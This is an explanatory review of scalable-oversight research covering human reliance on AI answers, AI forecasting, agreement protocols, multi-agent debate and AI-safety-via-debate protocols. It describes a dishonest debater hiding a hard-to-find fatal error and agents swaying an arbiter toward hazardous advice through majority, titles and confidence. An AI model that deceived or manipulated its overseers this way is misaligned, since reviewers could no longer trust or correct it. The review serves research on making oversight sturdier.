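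Recchia and colleagues re-examined the transcripts and found a simpler explanation for part of the gain. On a set of exam questions, people who answered correctly had sent the model 4.5 messages on average, compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly. Accuracy was highest when people sent no messages. One would expect this pattern if people answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer on the rest. But harder questions may also have led to longer conversations, so the pattern is only suggestive. It did not appear on a second set of questions, which were about long stories that people had no time to read, so they could hardly have known the answers beforehand.

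A person who answers the questions they know and copies a model on the rest can score higher than either would alone, without anyone checking the model's work. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40 of 100 four-option questions and guesses the other 60, getting 55 right. A model gets 70 right and is equally accurate on the questions the person knows and those they don't. If the person answers the 40 and copies the model on the 60, they get 40 + 42 = 82 right.

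A better model might get all of those 40 right and 54 of the other 60. It would score 94 both alone and with the person. Its six mistakes are all on questions where the person copies it, so the person catches none of them. Scalable oversight is needed for exactly those questions, and the earlier score of 82 was no evidence that the person could judge them.

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments of their own, using questions that most people would not know the answers to. In the first, 192 people each answered four two-option questions with help from GPT-3.5. The model alone was right 75% of the time, and people using it did significantly worse, at 69%. People who also read the model's arguments for both options were right 73% of the time, not significantly different from the model alone.

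The main experiment gave people more time and better tools. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they saw an answer from GPT-4, which got 75% of the questions right. They knew that it was usually but not always right. They then spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. Half of them also received a list of points to investigate, written by GPT-4.

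People with the list were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%, so neither group did better than someone who always accepted the model's answer. After their research, people were more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong, although their confidence rose more when it was right. Several said they had found nothing to contradict the model and took this as confirmation. For the questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts judged only 39% of its suggested points likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

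The models were old, the participants were not experts, and both methods were simple, so better methods may succeed where these failed. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test with human judges in which an oversight method beat simply showing people the answer that a frontier model chose to defend. A hypothetical reviewer who knows that a model is usually right and has just read its safety report would start from the same position as these freelancers.

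A company can decide which cases a person must check, instead of letting reviewers choose when to defer. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, tested this on 750 audits of patient records, in which an AI agent gives a verdict and states its confidence. Working alone, GPT-5.4 was right on 72.8% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 on 72.5%. To meet a reliability target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%. Similarly accurate agents can therefore need different amounts of supervision, because the amount also depends on how well a company can pick out the cases an agent gets wrong. Any rule that relies on the agent's confidence will still let through its confident mistakes.

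### Forecasting as a dated test

Forecasting avoids some of the problems of exam questions. Everyone commits to a probability before the event, so nobody can look up the answer, and the answer becomes known on a set date. Researchers can also compare AI systems with superforecasters, people who have been exceptionally accurate in forecasting tournaments.

In February Metaculus (2026), a platform where people forecast public events, projected that AI systems could overtake its general community by April 2026 and its professional forecasters by mid-2027. Its spring tournament suggested that the gap with the professionals was closing faster. Metaculus compared ten professionals with a team of ten leading bots on 99 questions. On a yes-or-no question, the bots' score was

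100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

where both probabilities are those given to what actually happened. A score of −20 means that if the professionals gave the outcome 50%, the bots gave it about 41%. At −1.25 the bots would have given it 49.4%.

| Tournament | Bots' average score against professionals | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
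| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |

The spring difference was small enough to be due to chance. Individually, nine of the ten professionals still beat every bot. The professionals had three days for each question and could read one another's forecasts and comments, while the bots had an hour and a half.

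The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on ForecastBench, a continuously updated set of questions. The institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it had to estimate how they would have done on newer questions. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment objects that this compares improving AI systems with a fixed human baseline. Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' work, but the institute accepts that its estimate becomes less reliable with time and planned to collect new human predictions in autumn 2026.

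Some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, and forecasters see the market price for these. Dominus (2026) calculated that by 11 August no forecaster, human or AI, had reliably beaten that price. AI systems that match superforecasters on these questions may therefore do so mostly because both stay close to the market price.

An AI won a seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time on 5 September 2026, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Other AI systems came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, and people came third and fourth. An AI built by the company Preseen had come third in the spring cup, but a forecaster who works with Preseen calls such placings "exhibition results" in Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026).

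The cup win is good evidence that AI systems now compete with the best people, but only weak evidence that they are better, partly because luck may have affected the result. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) calculated in *Foresight Arena* that a test needs about 350 yes-or-no questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a small but real advantage over market prices. They defined that advantage as an improvement of 0.02 in the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 or 0.

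### Does adding people to an AI forecast still help?

A less accurate forecaster can still improve a more accurate one if their errors differ enough. Suppose neither forecaster is systematically too high or too low. Let the AI's typical error be *a*, the person's larger typical error *b*, and the correlation between their errors *r*. The simple average of the two has an expected squared error of

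(*a*² + *b*² + 2*rab*) / 4

The squared error of a simple average is smaller than the AI's own *a*² only if *b*² + 2*rab* is less than 3*a*². If the person's typical error *b* is one and a half times the AI's, the correlation *r* must be below 0.25. With the best weights, the person helps whenever *r* is below *a*/*b*, here 0.67. At a correlation of 0.5, a simple average has a squared error 19% higher than the AI's, while giving the person a weight of one seventh makes it about 4% lower than the AI's. A person with useful information can therefore still make the forecast worse if given too much weight.

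In a tournament on predicting how well new ventures would do, no pairing of a person and a model beat the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, on its own. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) compared predicted rankings with the actual outcomes. Combining Gemini's forecasts with those of the best human expert lowered the correlation to 0.67. The forecasts were made separately and combined afterwards, so people and models working together might have done better.

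Other evidence suggests that people still have knowledge that the models lack. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) reports that studies usually fail to find synergy, but it also cites 2024 work in which human and AI predictions of scientific effects each contained information missing from the other. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) found that, among AI forecasters, Grok 4 contributed disproportionately to the best combinations because its predictions were less like those of other leading models. A person whose errors are unlike any model's could be valuable for the same reason.

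AI help improves human forecasts. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) describes a preregistered study, with its analysis fixed in advance, in which people forecast better with an AI assistant, even when its instructions made it overconfident. But beating unaided people is the easier of the two tests, and the result gives no reason to add a person to a forecast that the AI can make alone.

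People may have more to add on conditional questions, which ask what would happen if something else did, such as "If we deploy this model, how likely is a serious incident?" Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested such questions about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. Experts consulted by the blog's author expected gradual improvement and thought the systems were still behind the best superforecasters, but would not guess whether the systems were better or worse than an average smart person.

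## Does discussion improve on a vote?

A vote combines people's conclusions and discards their reasons, so in the invented case the expert who saw the failed test has only one vote in five. Discussion lets that expert persuade the others, but it can also spread mistakes, because a reviewer who is right may give way to several who are wrong.

Economists and computer scientists have worked out what discussion would achieve among perfectly rational people. Real discussions achieve much less, especially between AI models.

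### Agreement among ideal reasoners

The economist Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two honest and perfectly rational people cannot "agree to disagree" if two main conditions hold. First, they must share a prior, meaning that they would give the same probability to everything if neither had any private information. Second, their current opinions must be common knowledge, meaning that each knows the other's opinion, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end. Their opinions must then be equal, even if neither knows anything about the other's evidence.

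John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis showed in 1982 how two people with the same prior but different information can come to agree on the probability of an event. They take turns announcing their probabilities, each using Bayes' rule to take account of all the earlier announcements. If the world has only finitely many possible states, their probabilities eventually match.

Suppose two reviewers both start at 50% that a model is safe, and each runs a separate test. The first gets a result that is four times as likely if the model is safe, so she announces 80%. The second gets a result that is twice as likely if the model is dangerous, which on its own would put him at 33%. He can work out from her 80% how strong her evidence was. If the two tests err independently, he can combine the evidence by multiplying (4 × ½ = 2), which gives odds of 2 to 1, and announce 67%. She works backwards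 from his number and moves to 67% as well. They have pooled their results by exchanging two numbers, without describing either test.

If one ideal reasoner puts the chance of some event at 5% and a friend, also an ideal reasoner, then announces 90%, the friend should expect the first person's next estimate to average 90%. It may turn out higher or lower, depending on what the first person knows, but the friend has no reason to expect one over the other. Few real conversations go like this. The friend would normally hope to raise the first estimate a little.

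The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proved in *The Complexity of Agreement* that two people with a shared prior need to exchange only about 1/(δε²) messages for their estimates to come within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ. To come within 10 percentage points nine times out of ten, they need on the order of 1,000 messages, however much each of them knows. Each message can be as short as two bits. The reasoning is harder than the communication, because the method Aaronson found for people with limited computing power to imitate ideal reasoners is far too slow to use. Still, he concluded that the length of the conversation was not a major barrier to agreement, which leaves the question of why people start from different priors.

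### Agreeing without learning anything

Two people can agree without sharing most of what they know. *Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with random bits, which works equally well with coins. Two people each toss a fair coin and see only their own. When asked how likely the coins are to match, each says 50%, because the other coin is equally likely to show heads or tails. They agree at once, and hearing each other's estimates doesn't change their minds, since each would have said 50% whichever way their coin had landed. If either had said how their coin landed, the other would have known whether the coins matched.

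Discussion can improve on a vote when each reviewer has only part of the safety evidence. Suppose a new model passed one of two tests and failed the other, and one of the tests was faulty. One reviewer knows which test the model passed, and another knows which test was faulty. Neither can tell whether the model passed the sound test, so both put the probability at 50%. Voting or sharing these probabilities would not help them, but if they shared what they know about the tests, they could work out the answer.

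*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, a 2024 work on reasoning under constraints, poses the open question of when the estimate two people agree on is close to correct. Researchers trying to make agreement work for real models found part of the answer.

### Protocols that real models can follow

Ideal reasoners need a prior over every possible state of the world, which no person or model has. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) replaces that requirement with one that software can meet. A model and a doctor, each with different information, see one patient a day. Starting with the model, they take turns stating a probability until two successive numbers are within a chosen margin ε of each other. They then learn the true outcome.

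The requirement is a form of calibration. Across all the days when the doctor's estimate was 30% and the model's next estimate was 60%, the outcome should occur 60% of the time. The same must hold for every other pair of successive estimates, including those where the doctor's estimate follows the model's.

This is enough to force agreement. If the outcome occurs 60% of the time, a forecast of 30% has an average squared error of 0.6 × 0.7² + 0.4 × 0.3² = 0.33. A reply of 60% has an error of 0.24, which is lower by 0.09, the square of the gap between the two forecasts. Any reply that differs from the last forecast by more than ε therefore cuts the error by more than ε². If the two parties still differ by more than ε on a fraction δ of days, each round lowers the average error over all days by more than δε². The error starts at no more than 1 and cannot fall below zero, so there can be at most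 1/(δε²) such rounds, the same limit that Aaronson found for ideal reasoners. This also explains why the final forecasts are more accurate than the ones either party started with.

Collina and colleagues give an algorithm that makes any model approximately meet the requirement, whoever it is talking to. In another version, the two parties name only the action they prefer, such as a treatment, not a number. With more than two parties, it is enough for one of them to be calibrated with each of the others.

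The guarantee depends on two demanding assumptions. The first is that the person is also calibrated in this sense, which no algorithm can ensure. The second is that the parties learn the true outcome after each conversation, over a long series of cases, because that is how they stay calibrated. A hospital can often provide these outcomes, but a company deciding whether to release a model that may be scheming cannot. The protocol therefore does not solve the problem of judging answers that nobody can check.

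This protocol would also fail in the coin example, since two people who always say 50% are perfectly calibrated. In the 2025 paper, Collina and colleagues therefore worked out when agreement does pool information. The condition is roughly that whenever the combined information would predict better than a constant guess, at least one party's information must also do so alone, if only slightly. The two parties can then reach forecasts as good as those of the best rule, from a given class, that uses everything both of them know. The coin example doesn't meet this condition because neither coin alone is of any use for the prediction. For ideal reasoners with a shared prior, the same paper proves that the agreed forecast is always at least as accurate as the best weighted sum of the two parties' information.

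Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, kept the ideal reasoners but dropped the shared prior, on the grounds that people and AI systems will rarely have one. For two agents and one task, the number of messages they need is then at most of the order of

*D* + 1/(ε²δ²)

where *D* is the number of possible states of the task. The second term resembles Aaronson's bound, but the first can be enormous. A task that takes 30 yes-or-no facts to describe has 2³⁰ states, or about a billion. Nayebi also proved a lower bound, which rules out any way to speed up agreement as the number of tasks or agents becomes exponentially large. Agents with limited computing power and noisy messages do far worse still. These are limits on fully general agreement, and Nayebi expects narrower cases to be more feasible. But even this expensive agreement means only that two estimates match, so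 the agents could still be in the position of the people with the coins.

### Why similar AI agents gain little from talking

In 2023 Yilun Du and colleagues had several copies of a language model answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own over several rounds. The researchers reported that this improved accuracy, and many others built on the idea. In later comparisons, however, sampling a model several times and taking a vote often did as well.

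*Debate or Vote* (Choi et al., 2025) offers an explanation that treats an agent's belief as a set of imaginary votes for each possible answer. In each round, every agent states an answer chosen at random, with probability proportional to its votes for that answer. It then adds one vote for each answer it reads from the other agents.

Suppose five agents face a question with two possible answers, and each starts with six votes for the right answer and four for the wrong one. Each therefore believes in the right answer at 60% and states it 60% of the time. An agent that reads the other four answers will on average see 2.4 right ones and 1.6 wrong ones. Its expected belief in the right answer after the round is

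(6 + 2.4) / (10 + 4) = 0.6

A participant's belief in the right answer rises to 71% if all four of the others give that answer, and falls to 43% if all four give the wrong one. These changes cancel out on average, so the belief is what mathematicians call a martingale, and a further round of discussion is not expected to raise or lower it.

A majority vote on the agents' first answers would be right 68.3% of the time, compared with 67.8% for a second vote after the round of discussion. Each agent is as accurate as before, but they have all read much the same answers and are more likely to make the same mistakes, which reduces the effective number of independent votes.

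The proof assumes that each agent's belief equals the average belief of the agents it hears from. Making one agent better than the rest is not enough for discussion to raise the group's average. If all hold their beliefs equally firmly and everyone hears everyone, the better agent's belief falls by as much as the others' beliefs rise in total. For the average to rise, right answers must have more influence than wrong ones. If right answers came with reasons the others could verify, so that each counted as two votes, an agent's expected belief in the example would rise from 60% to about 65% in one round.

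Choi and colleagues tested the theory with copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024. Each copy could read all the others' answers. The table gives the average accuracy of the individual copies before discussion and in the fifth round.

| Task | First round | Fifth round |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 54.0% | 49.4% |
| School mathematics problems | 77.4% | 72.9% |
| Professional medicine | 80.2% | 80.2% |
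| Formal logic | 49.4% | 40.5% |
| Completing everyday scenes | 79.0% | 78.7% |
| Common-sense questions | 82.3% | 83.4% |
| Predicting which reply people prefer | 46.1% | 45.6% |

Accuracy changed by about a point or less on four of the tasks, as the theory predicts. It fell by between four and nine points on arithmetic, school mathematics and formal logic. A martingale does not explain this steady fall, because its expected change is zero. The agents persuaded one another to abandon right answers more often than to adopt them.

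Hu and colleagues proposed a more hopeful theory in the same year. They treat each answer as evidence about an underlying idea that explains the question. If at least one agent gives an answer that fits the correct idea better than it fits any other, the rest can recognise and build on it, so the group can beat a majority vote. Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, argue that both theories are right about different situations, and that agents should talk only when discussion is likely to correct something. In their system, one model answers alone and consults another only if the probabilities it gave to the words of its answer suggest low confidence. They report accuracy comparable to a full discussion with little more computation than a single model uses.

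Suppose the first model is unsure on 30% of questions, a consulted model offers a good answer on half of those, and hearing a good answer raises the chance of being right by 20 percentage points. By their estimate, overall accuracy then rises by at least 0.3 × 0.5 × 20 = 3 points. But this assumes that hearing a poor answer does no harm on average, which the results on arithmetic and logic give reason to doubt. The system also never consults another model when the first is confidently wrong.

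### When the comparison is fair

Agents that talk for several rounds generate far more text than one agent, and models often do better when they can reason for longer. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) therefore allowed a single agent and several kinds of group the same total number of "thinking tokens", the pieces of text a model produces before it answers. Answering each question required using several facts in sequence, and another model graded the answers against a key.

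They expected the single agent to do at least as well because, according to information theory, a message cannot reveal more about the answer than the information it was written from. An ideal agent with all the information could write the same message to itself and act on it, so it need never do worse than an agent that receives only the message.

With a limit of 500 tokens, a single agent averaged 39.0% accuracy across four models and two sets of questions. Two agents that shared the same limit and criticised each other's answers, with a final step to combine them, averaged 38.0%. With only 100 tokens, the two agents led by 37.0% to 29.0%, but Tran and Kiela discount this result because neither setup had room for useful reasoning. On one set of questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro also did better as a pair at 500 tokens, by 66.0% to 60.0%. That comparison may not have been equal, because the Gemini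 models produced more visible reasoning when several agents shared the limit.

The argument from information theory assumes that all the agents start from the same material. It therefore does not apply to the expert who has seen the failed test, because in that case no single reviewer starts with everything the group knows. Tran and Kiela also expect groups to become competitive with a single agent when that agent uses a long or cluttered text poorly, as real models sometimes do.

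In one test of AI judges, discussion made verdicts less accurate in every arrangement tried. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *SLMJury*, asked small models to decide whether solutions to mathematics, science and general questions were correct. Three judges gave independent verdicts, then criticised one another's verdicts and revised their own for up to five rounds. If they still disagreed, the majority decided. Accuracy fell both when the judges were different models and when they were copies of one model.

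The judges in this study could see the correct answer, so much of their job was to compare it with the solution they were judging. Discussion could add little to that comparison and might talk a judge out of the obvious verdict. Voting without discussion hardly helped either. It was 0.06 percentage points more accurate than the best single judges, which were right nearly 90% of the time.

### When reviewers are looking for mistakes

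Discussion did much better in a study where the judges had to search for errors. In *Reasoning Jury*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave panels of models 200 worked solutions to advanced mathematics problems, in which people had marked the faulty steps. Each model first read a solution alone and listed the errors it found, with the step and the evidence for each. A moderator that could not see the problem or the solution then ran a discussion, choosing who spoke next and asking models to defend or give up particular claims, until they agreed or had nothing new to add.

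The scores below, from 0 to 100, combine the share of faulty steps a panel caught with the share of sound steps it left alone. In the third column, one model read the solution and merged all the jurors' lists, with no discussion.

| Panel | Best single juror | One model merges the lists | Jurors discuss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three copies of gpt-oss-120b | 69.3 | 80.3 | 82.3 |
| Five small or medium open models | 65.4 | 79.3 | 80.8 |
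| Five large open models | 69.4 | 78.8 | 80.2 |
| Four strong models without GPT-5.4 | 73.7 | 81.3 | 81.7 |
| The same four with GPT-5.4 | 83.9 | 83.2 | 84.4 |

Every panel but the last beat its best member by at least eight points. Three copies of a cheap open model nearly matched GPT-5.4, the strongest single judge, and beat Claude Opus 4.6 at about a sixth of its cost. This is surprising because repeated samples from one model count for little more than one vote when they choose between two answers.

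Looking for faults is different because one juror can notice what the others overlook. If three jurors each independently notice half of the faulty steps, together they notice 87.5% of them, but a majority notices only 50%. In the study, jurors seldom flagged exactly the same step, so a majority vote discarded most of what they had found and scored roughly 9 to 26 points below the discussing panels.

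Most of the gain came from pooling the lists. Accepting every fault that any juror had listed did better than discussion in two of six panels and worse in four. Merging the lists without discussion came within two points of discussion in every panel. With only 200 solutions, a gap that small could be due to chance. Merging also cost about half as much as discussion for the three copies of gpt-oss-120b. Discussion produced a single list in which the jurors had argued over each claim, but the study did not test whether their explanations were accurate.

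A further experiment suggests that the jury's explanations add useful information that votes and probabilities leave out. A model tried again on 877 competition solutions that the jury had flagged, 57.6% of which had reached the right answer. When it was told only which steps were suspect, it got 71.2% right. When it could also read what the jury thought was wrong and how serious it was, it got 76.2% right.

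In the invented case, it may be better to ask each reviewer "What is wrong with this report?" than "Is the model safe?" Everyone would then learn of a fault even if only one of the five reviewers had found it. The panel would still have to decide whether the faults were serious enough to block the release, and a shared mistake can mislead all of them in that kind of judgement.

### Disagreement that changes nothing

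A lively discussion can leave everyone's opinions unchanged. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) had groups of two or three models discuss 50 questions of political and social opinion and told them to be friendly, neutral or hostile in each reply. The models included three versions of GPT-5.6. Depending on the group, 70.7% to 96.3% of replies reported strong agreement with the previous speaker under friendly instructions, compared with 9.5% to 19.3% under hostile ones.

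The models ended a discussion holding the same option they had started with in 92.2% to 96.6% of cases. Qian could read the probabilities that two open models gave to each option, and both models stayed nearly certain of their choice even after the other side objected. One of them became less willing to endorse its earlier reasoning but kept its conclusion.

These questions have no right answer, so a model that kept its opinion was not necessarily stubborn. But a lot of disagreement in a transcript is poor evidence that anyone reconsidered. If a company told its AI reviewers to challenge one another, it would probably get a transcript full of challenges, but the final verdicts might be the same as if the reviewers had voted at the start.

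### Pressure to agree

When a question has a right answer, groups of models often settle on a wrong one too early. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) compared 3,211 failed discussions on subjects such as medicine, finance and coding with 500 successful ones. An AI system labelled what had gone wrong in each failed discussion, and its labels largely matched those of human annotators on a sample.

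Errors of reasoning were equally common in failed and successful discussions, at 35%. But agents went on to agree prematurely in 71% of the failed discussions, compared with 20% of the successful ones, and to persist with a wrong view of the problem in 60%, compared with 8%. Many failures first appeared in the second round, when the agents had just read one another's answers. Some of the difference in premature agreement comes from how the discussions were labelled, because a group that agrees on a wrong answer will nearly always look as though it agreed too soon.

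When different set-ups were compared on the same questions, letting agents look up documents helped far more than adding agents. Access to documents cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on questions that required several facts, while increasing the group from three agents to seven made no significant difference. The larger groups made fewer reasoning errors, but they more often overrode a minority that had the right answer.

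In *When Debate Amplifies Risk*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of social pressure by keeping the evidence fixed and changing only who argued for what, and how. They wrote 100 cases in which the sources mixed safe advice with hazardous advice. Agents discussed each case, then a separate model, the arbiter, read the sources and the transcript and decided what to recommend. As arbiter, DeepSeek's chat model never adopted the hazardous advice after a neutral discussion among five agents. It adopted the hazardous advice in every case when three of the five agents argued for it, and also when the agents arguing for it spoke with great confidence while the others hedged. When an agent arguing for the hazardous advice had an invented senior title, the model adopted it in 86% of cases.

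Groups of three were less dangerous than groups of five, with rates of 68%, 14% and 33% under the same three kinds of pressure. The other models tested, including GPT-4o, also gave way in most cases.

The experimenters chose which agents would argue for the hazardous advice, so these figures do not measure how often a group would arrive at it unprompted. All four models are also old. The study does establish that the model summing up a discussion can be swayed by head counts, titles and tone, even when it has the evidence. The arbiter may therefore be a weaker point than the participants, who rarely changed their positions in Qian's study.

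Telling the arbiter to resist peer pressure did not work. When the majority backed hazardous advice, the software could not read 81% of the arbiter's answers. Mao and colleagues had more success when they changed the procedure. The arbiter first reads only the sources and records a decision. It then reads the transcript with names, titles and expressions of confidence removed, and may change its decision only if the discussion produced evidence it had not considered. With this procedure, no model adopted the hazardous advice in more than 2% of cases.

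The recorded decision mattered most. In a separate comparison, the rate under majority pressure rose from 5% to 16% without it, even with names and titles removed. But the arbiter was never wrong on these cases when it judged the sources alone, so the procedure succeeded mainly by keeping the discussion from changing its decision. If an arbiter misread the evidence and first decided wrongly, a colleague could point out the misreading but would have no new evidence to offer, so a strict version of the rule would let the mistake stand.

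## What can a debate between two AI systems guarantee in theory?

In a group discussion, no agent has a particular reason to challenge the others' answers, and the group often settles on a wrong answer. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a form of debate designed to give each AI system a reason to find the other's mistakes, and to leave the judge with only the last disputed point to check.

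Two AI systems each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements until they reach a limit. A human judge then picks the system that gave the most useful true information. One system's win is the other's loss, and both learn by playing many such games. Once trained, a system can answer questions without debating.

The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If that is true, the best strategy for both sides should be to tell the truth as convincingly as possible. Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can establish whether the claim holds in a given setting.

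The first example in "AI safety via debate" is a question about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an express service takes only two weeks. If the debate had stopped one move earlier, the judge might have picked the wrong winner. The debate ends when neither side expects another statement to change the judge's mind.

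The debaters follow one line of argument rather than listing everything relevant to the choice, such as beaches and prices. A debater who abandons that line, for example by suddenly proposing Hawaii, loses. A single line can be enough because a strong opponent would have taken a better one if it existed. Similarly, an amateur can learn which of two Go professionals is stronger by watching one game, without understanding the moves.

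### Following a false claim to its source

Another of their examples, counting prime numbers, shows why a false claim must contain an error in at least one of its parts. There are six primes below 16: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. Suppose Alice claims there are seven. In each round she must divide the disputed range in half and say how many primes each half contains. Bob then picks the half where her count is wrong.

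| Round | Alice's disputed claim | How she divides it | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 primes from 0 to 15 | 4 from 0 to 7, 3 from 8 to 15 | 8 to 15 |
| 2 | 3 primes from 8 to 15 | 1 from 8 to 11, 2 from 12 to 15 | 12 to 15 |
| 3 | 2 primes from 12 to 15 | 1 from 12 to 13, 1 from 14 to 15 | 14 to 15 |
| 4 | 1 prime from 14 to 15 | 14 is not prime, 15 is prime | 15 |

The judge checks that each pair of counts adds up and that 15 is 3 × 5, so Alice loses. She could have put the extra prime elsewhere, but if a total is wrong, the count for at least one half of the range must be wrong too. If she had said six, she could have given a true answer to every challenge. Doubling the range adds only one round, so a dispute about the first billion numbers would take about 30 rounds.

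### What perfect play could achieve

Irving and colleagues used complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory it takes to solve a problem, to work out how far this idea extends. They replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time program, one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, such as its square.

Working alone, this judge can answer only questions that it can solve. If an AI system proposes a solution, the judge can also handle questions whose solutions are easy to check, such as a sudoku. An opponent extends the range of questions further. In a debate with two moves, Alice wins if she has a move that convinces the judge whatever Bob replies. In a longer debate, she needs a first move that, whatever Bob replies, leaves her a second move that works whatever he replies next, and so on until the judge agrees with her.

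If the number of moves can grow polynomially with the length of the question, perfect play gives the right answer to every problem in PSPACE, the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Examples include whether the first player can force a win in a turn-limited game of Go, and whether a simulation reaches a given state after exponentially many steps. The proof is short because it relies on a textbook result that any PSPACE problem can be expressed as alternating moves and replies.

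This theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge always checks the last step correctly. Irving and colleagues call the theorem an analogy and do not expect real systems to solve all of PSPACE. The debaters must also be able to show the judge the relevant facts. For example, two systems cannot usefully debate how a coin landed if nobody reveals the coin.

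The only experiment in the 2018 paper used facts of this kind. A simple image classifier served as the judge and saw only a few pixels of a handwritten digit. When two competing agents chose which pixels to reveal, the judge's accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. The agents could choose misleading pixels but could not lie about their values.

### Flaws that nobody can find

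Bob won the argument about primes because he knew which half of each range was wrong, but real debaters may not know which part of an argument is wrong. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described tests with human debaters and judges. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate, and they had no remedy. This became known as the obfuscated-arguments problem.

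Suppose, for example, that Alice claims a number hundreds of digits long is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. A fast test can show both debaters that the number has factors, but it does not reveal them, and no fast method for finding them is known. Alice divides the candidates for the smaller factor into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob knows that one of these claims is false but not which one. If he guesses, Alice divides the range he chose into ten again. After six rounds, the chance that he has chosen the range containing the factor every time is one in a million.

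The 2018 theorem still holds, because a Bob with unlimited computing power could find the factor. But a real Bob would lose to an opponent defending a claim that both of them know is false. A safety report could raise the same difficulty if a reviewer had good statistical reasons to think that one of its thousand steps was wrong but couldn't say which.

### Writing out the whole argument

One solution is to make Alice show all her work. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, considered questions that people could settle by following a written procedure, given enough time. Alice carries out the procedure and records every step. Bob checks the record and, if he finds a mistake, points to the step that contains it. The judge checks only that step, using the earlier steps it depends on.

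This limits how much work an honest debater must do. Bob only has to repeat a procedure of known length, and he can recognise a wrong step because he knows the rule that produces each step. An honest debater can therefore win with a polynomial amount of work, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. "Doubly efficient" means that the honest debater's work and the judge's work are both limited. In the factoring example, a record showing that every range is free of factors would be impossibly long, but the fast test showing that the number is not prime is short enough to write out.

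Each debater can also cross-examine a copy of its opponent that has not seen the earlier messages. This makes lying harder, because the separate copies have to give consistent answers.

Some steps depend on human judgement, and people disagree. Suppose Alice reviews studies of whether caffeine helps students learn and leaves one out because she thinks its methods are flawed. She must state the probability that a human rater would agree, say 75%. If Bob objects, human raters judge the question, and Alice wins if the share who agree with her is close enough to 75%.

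The number of ratings needed does not grow with the length of the argument, as long as small shifts in human opinion cannot add up to a large change in the conclusion. It can still be enormous. Even when an argument passes on such shifts without magnifying them, the constants in the published protocol require the judge to detect a discrepancy of one part in 600, which takes about 20 million ratings of the disputed step. However, constants in such proofs are often much larger than necessary.

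The method also works only when a complete argument exists that people could check. For example, an AI system that had written a large program would have to document how and why every part works. Debate was meant to handle long arguments, and the 2018 version let the debaters skip all but one branch of the argument.

### Putting a probability on every claim

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, let the debaters skip most of the argument again but no longer require Bob to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, defends an answer. Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely each of her claims is to be true:

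1. Alice answers the question, and Bob states a probability for the claim she is defending.
2. Alice breaks the claim into smaller ones.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the smaller claims, including how likely they are to be true or false together.
4. Alice picks one of the smaller claims and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right. They then repeat the process with that claim.
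5. When the claims are simple enough, a human judges the last one.

At each level, the protocol compares the probability Bob gave a claim with the probability implied by his estimates for its parts or, at the bottom level, with the human verdict. If Alice correctly predicted the direction of Bob's error, she gains an amount proportional to its size, and Bob loses the same amount. If she predicted the wrong direction, she loses that amount and Bob gains it.

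In the factoring example, Bob can say that exactly one of the ten ranges contains the smaller factor and that all ten are equally likely. Each of Alice's ten claims then has a 90% chance of being true, while her main claim, that the number is prime, has no chance. These estimates are consistent, so she cannot gain by pointing out a contradiction. Suppose she picks a range, says that 90% is too low, and a judge then checks that range. Nine times in ten she gains 0.1, and once in ten she loses 0.9, so her average gain is

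0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

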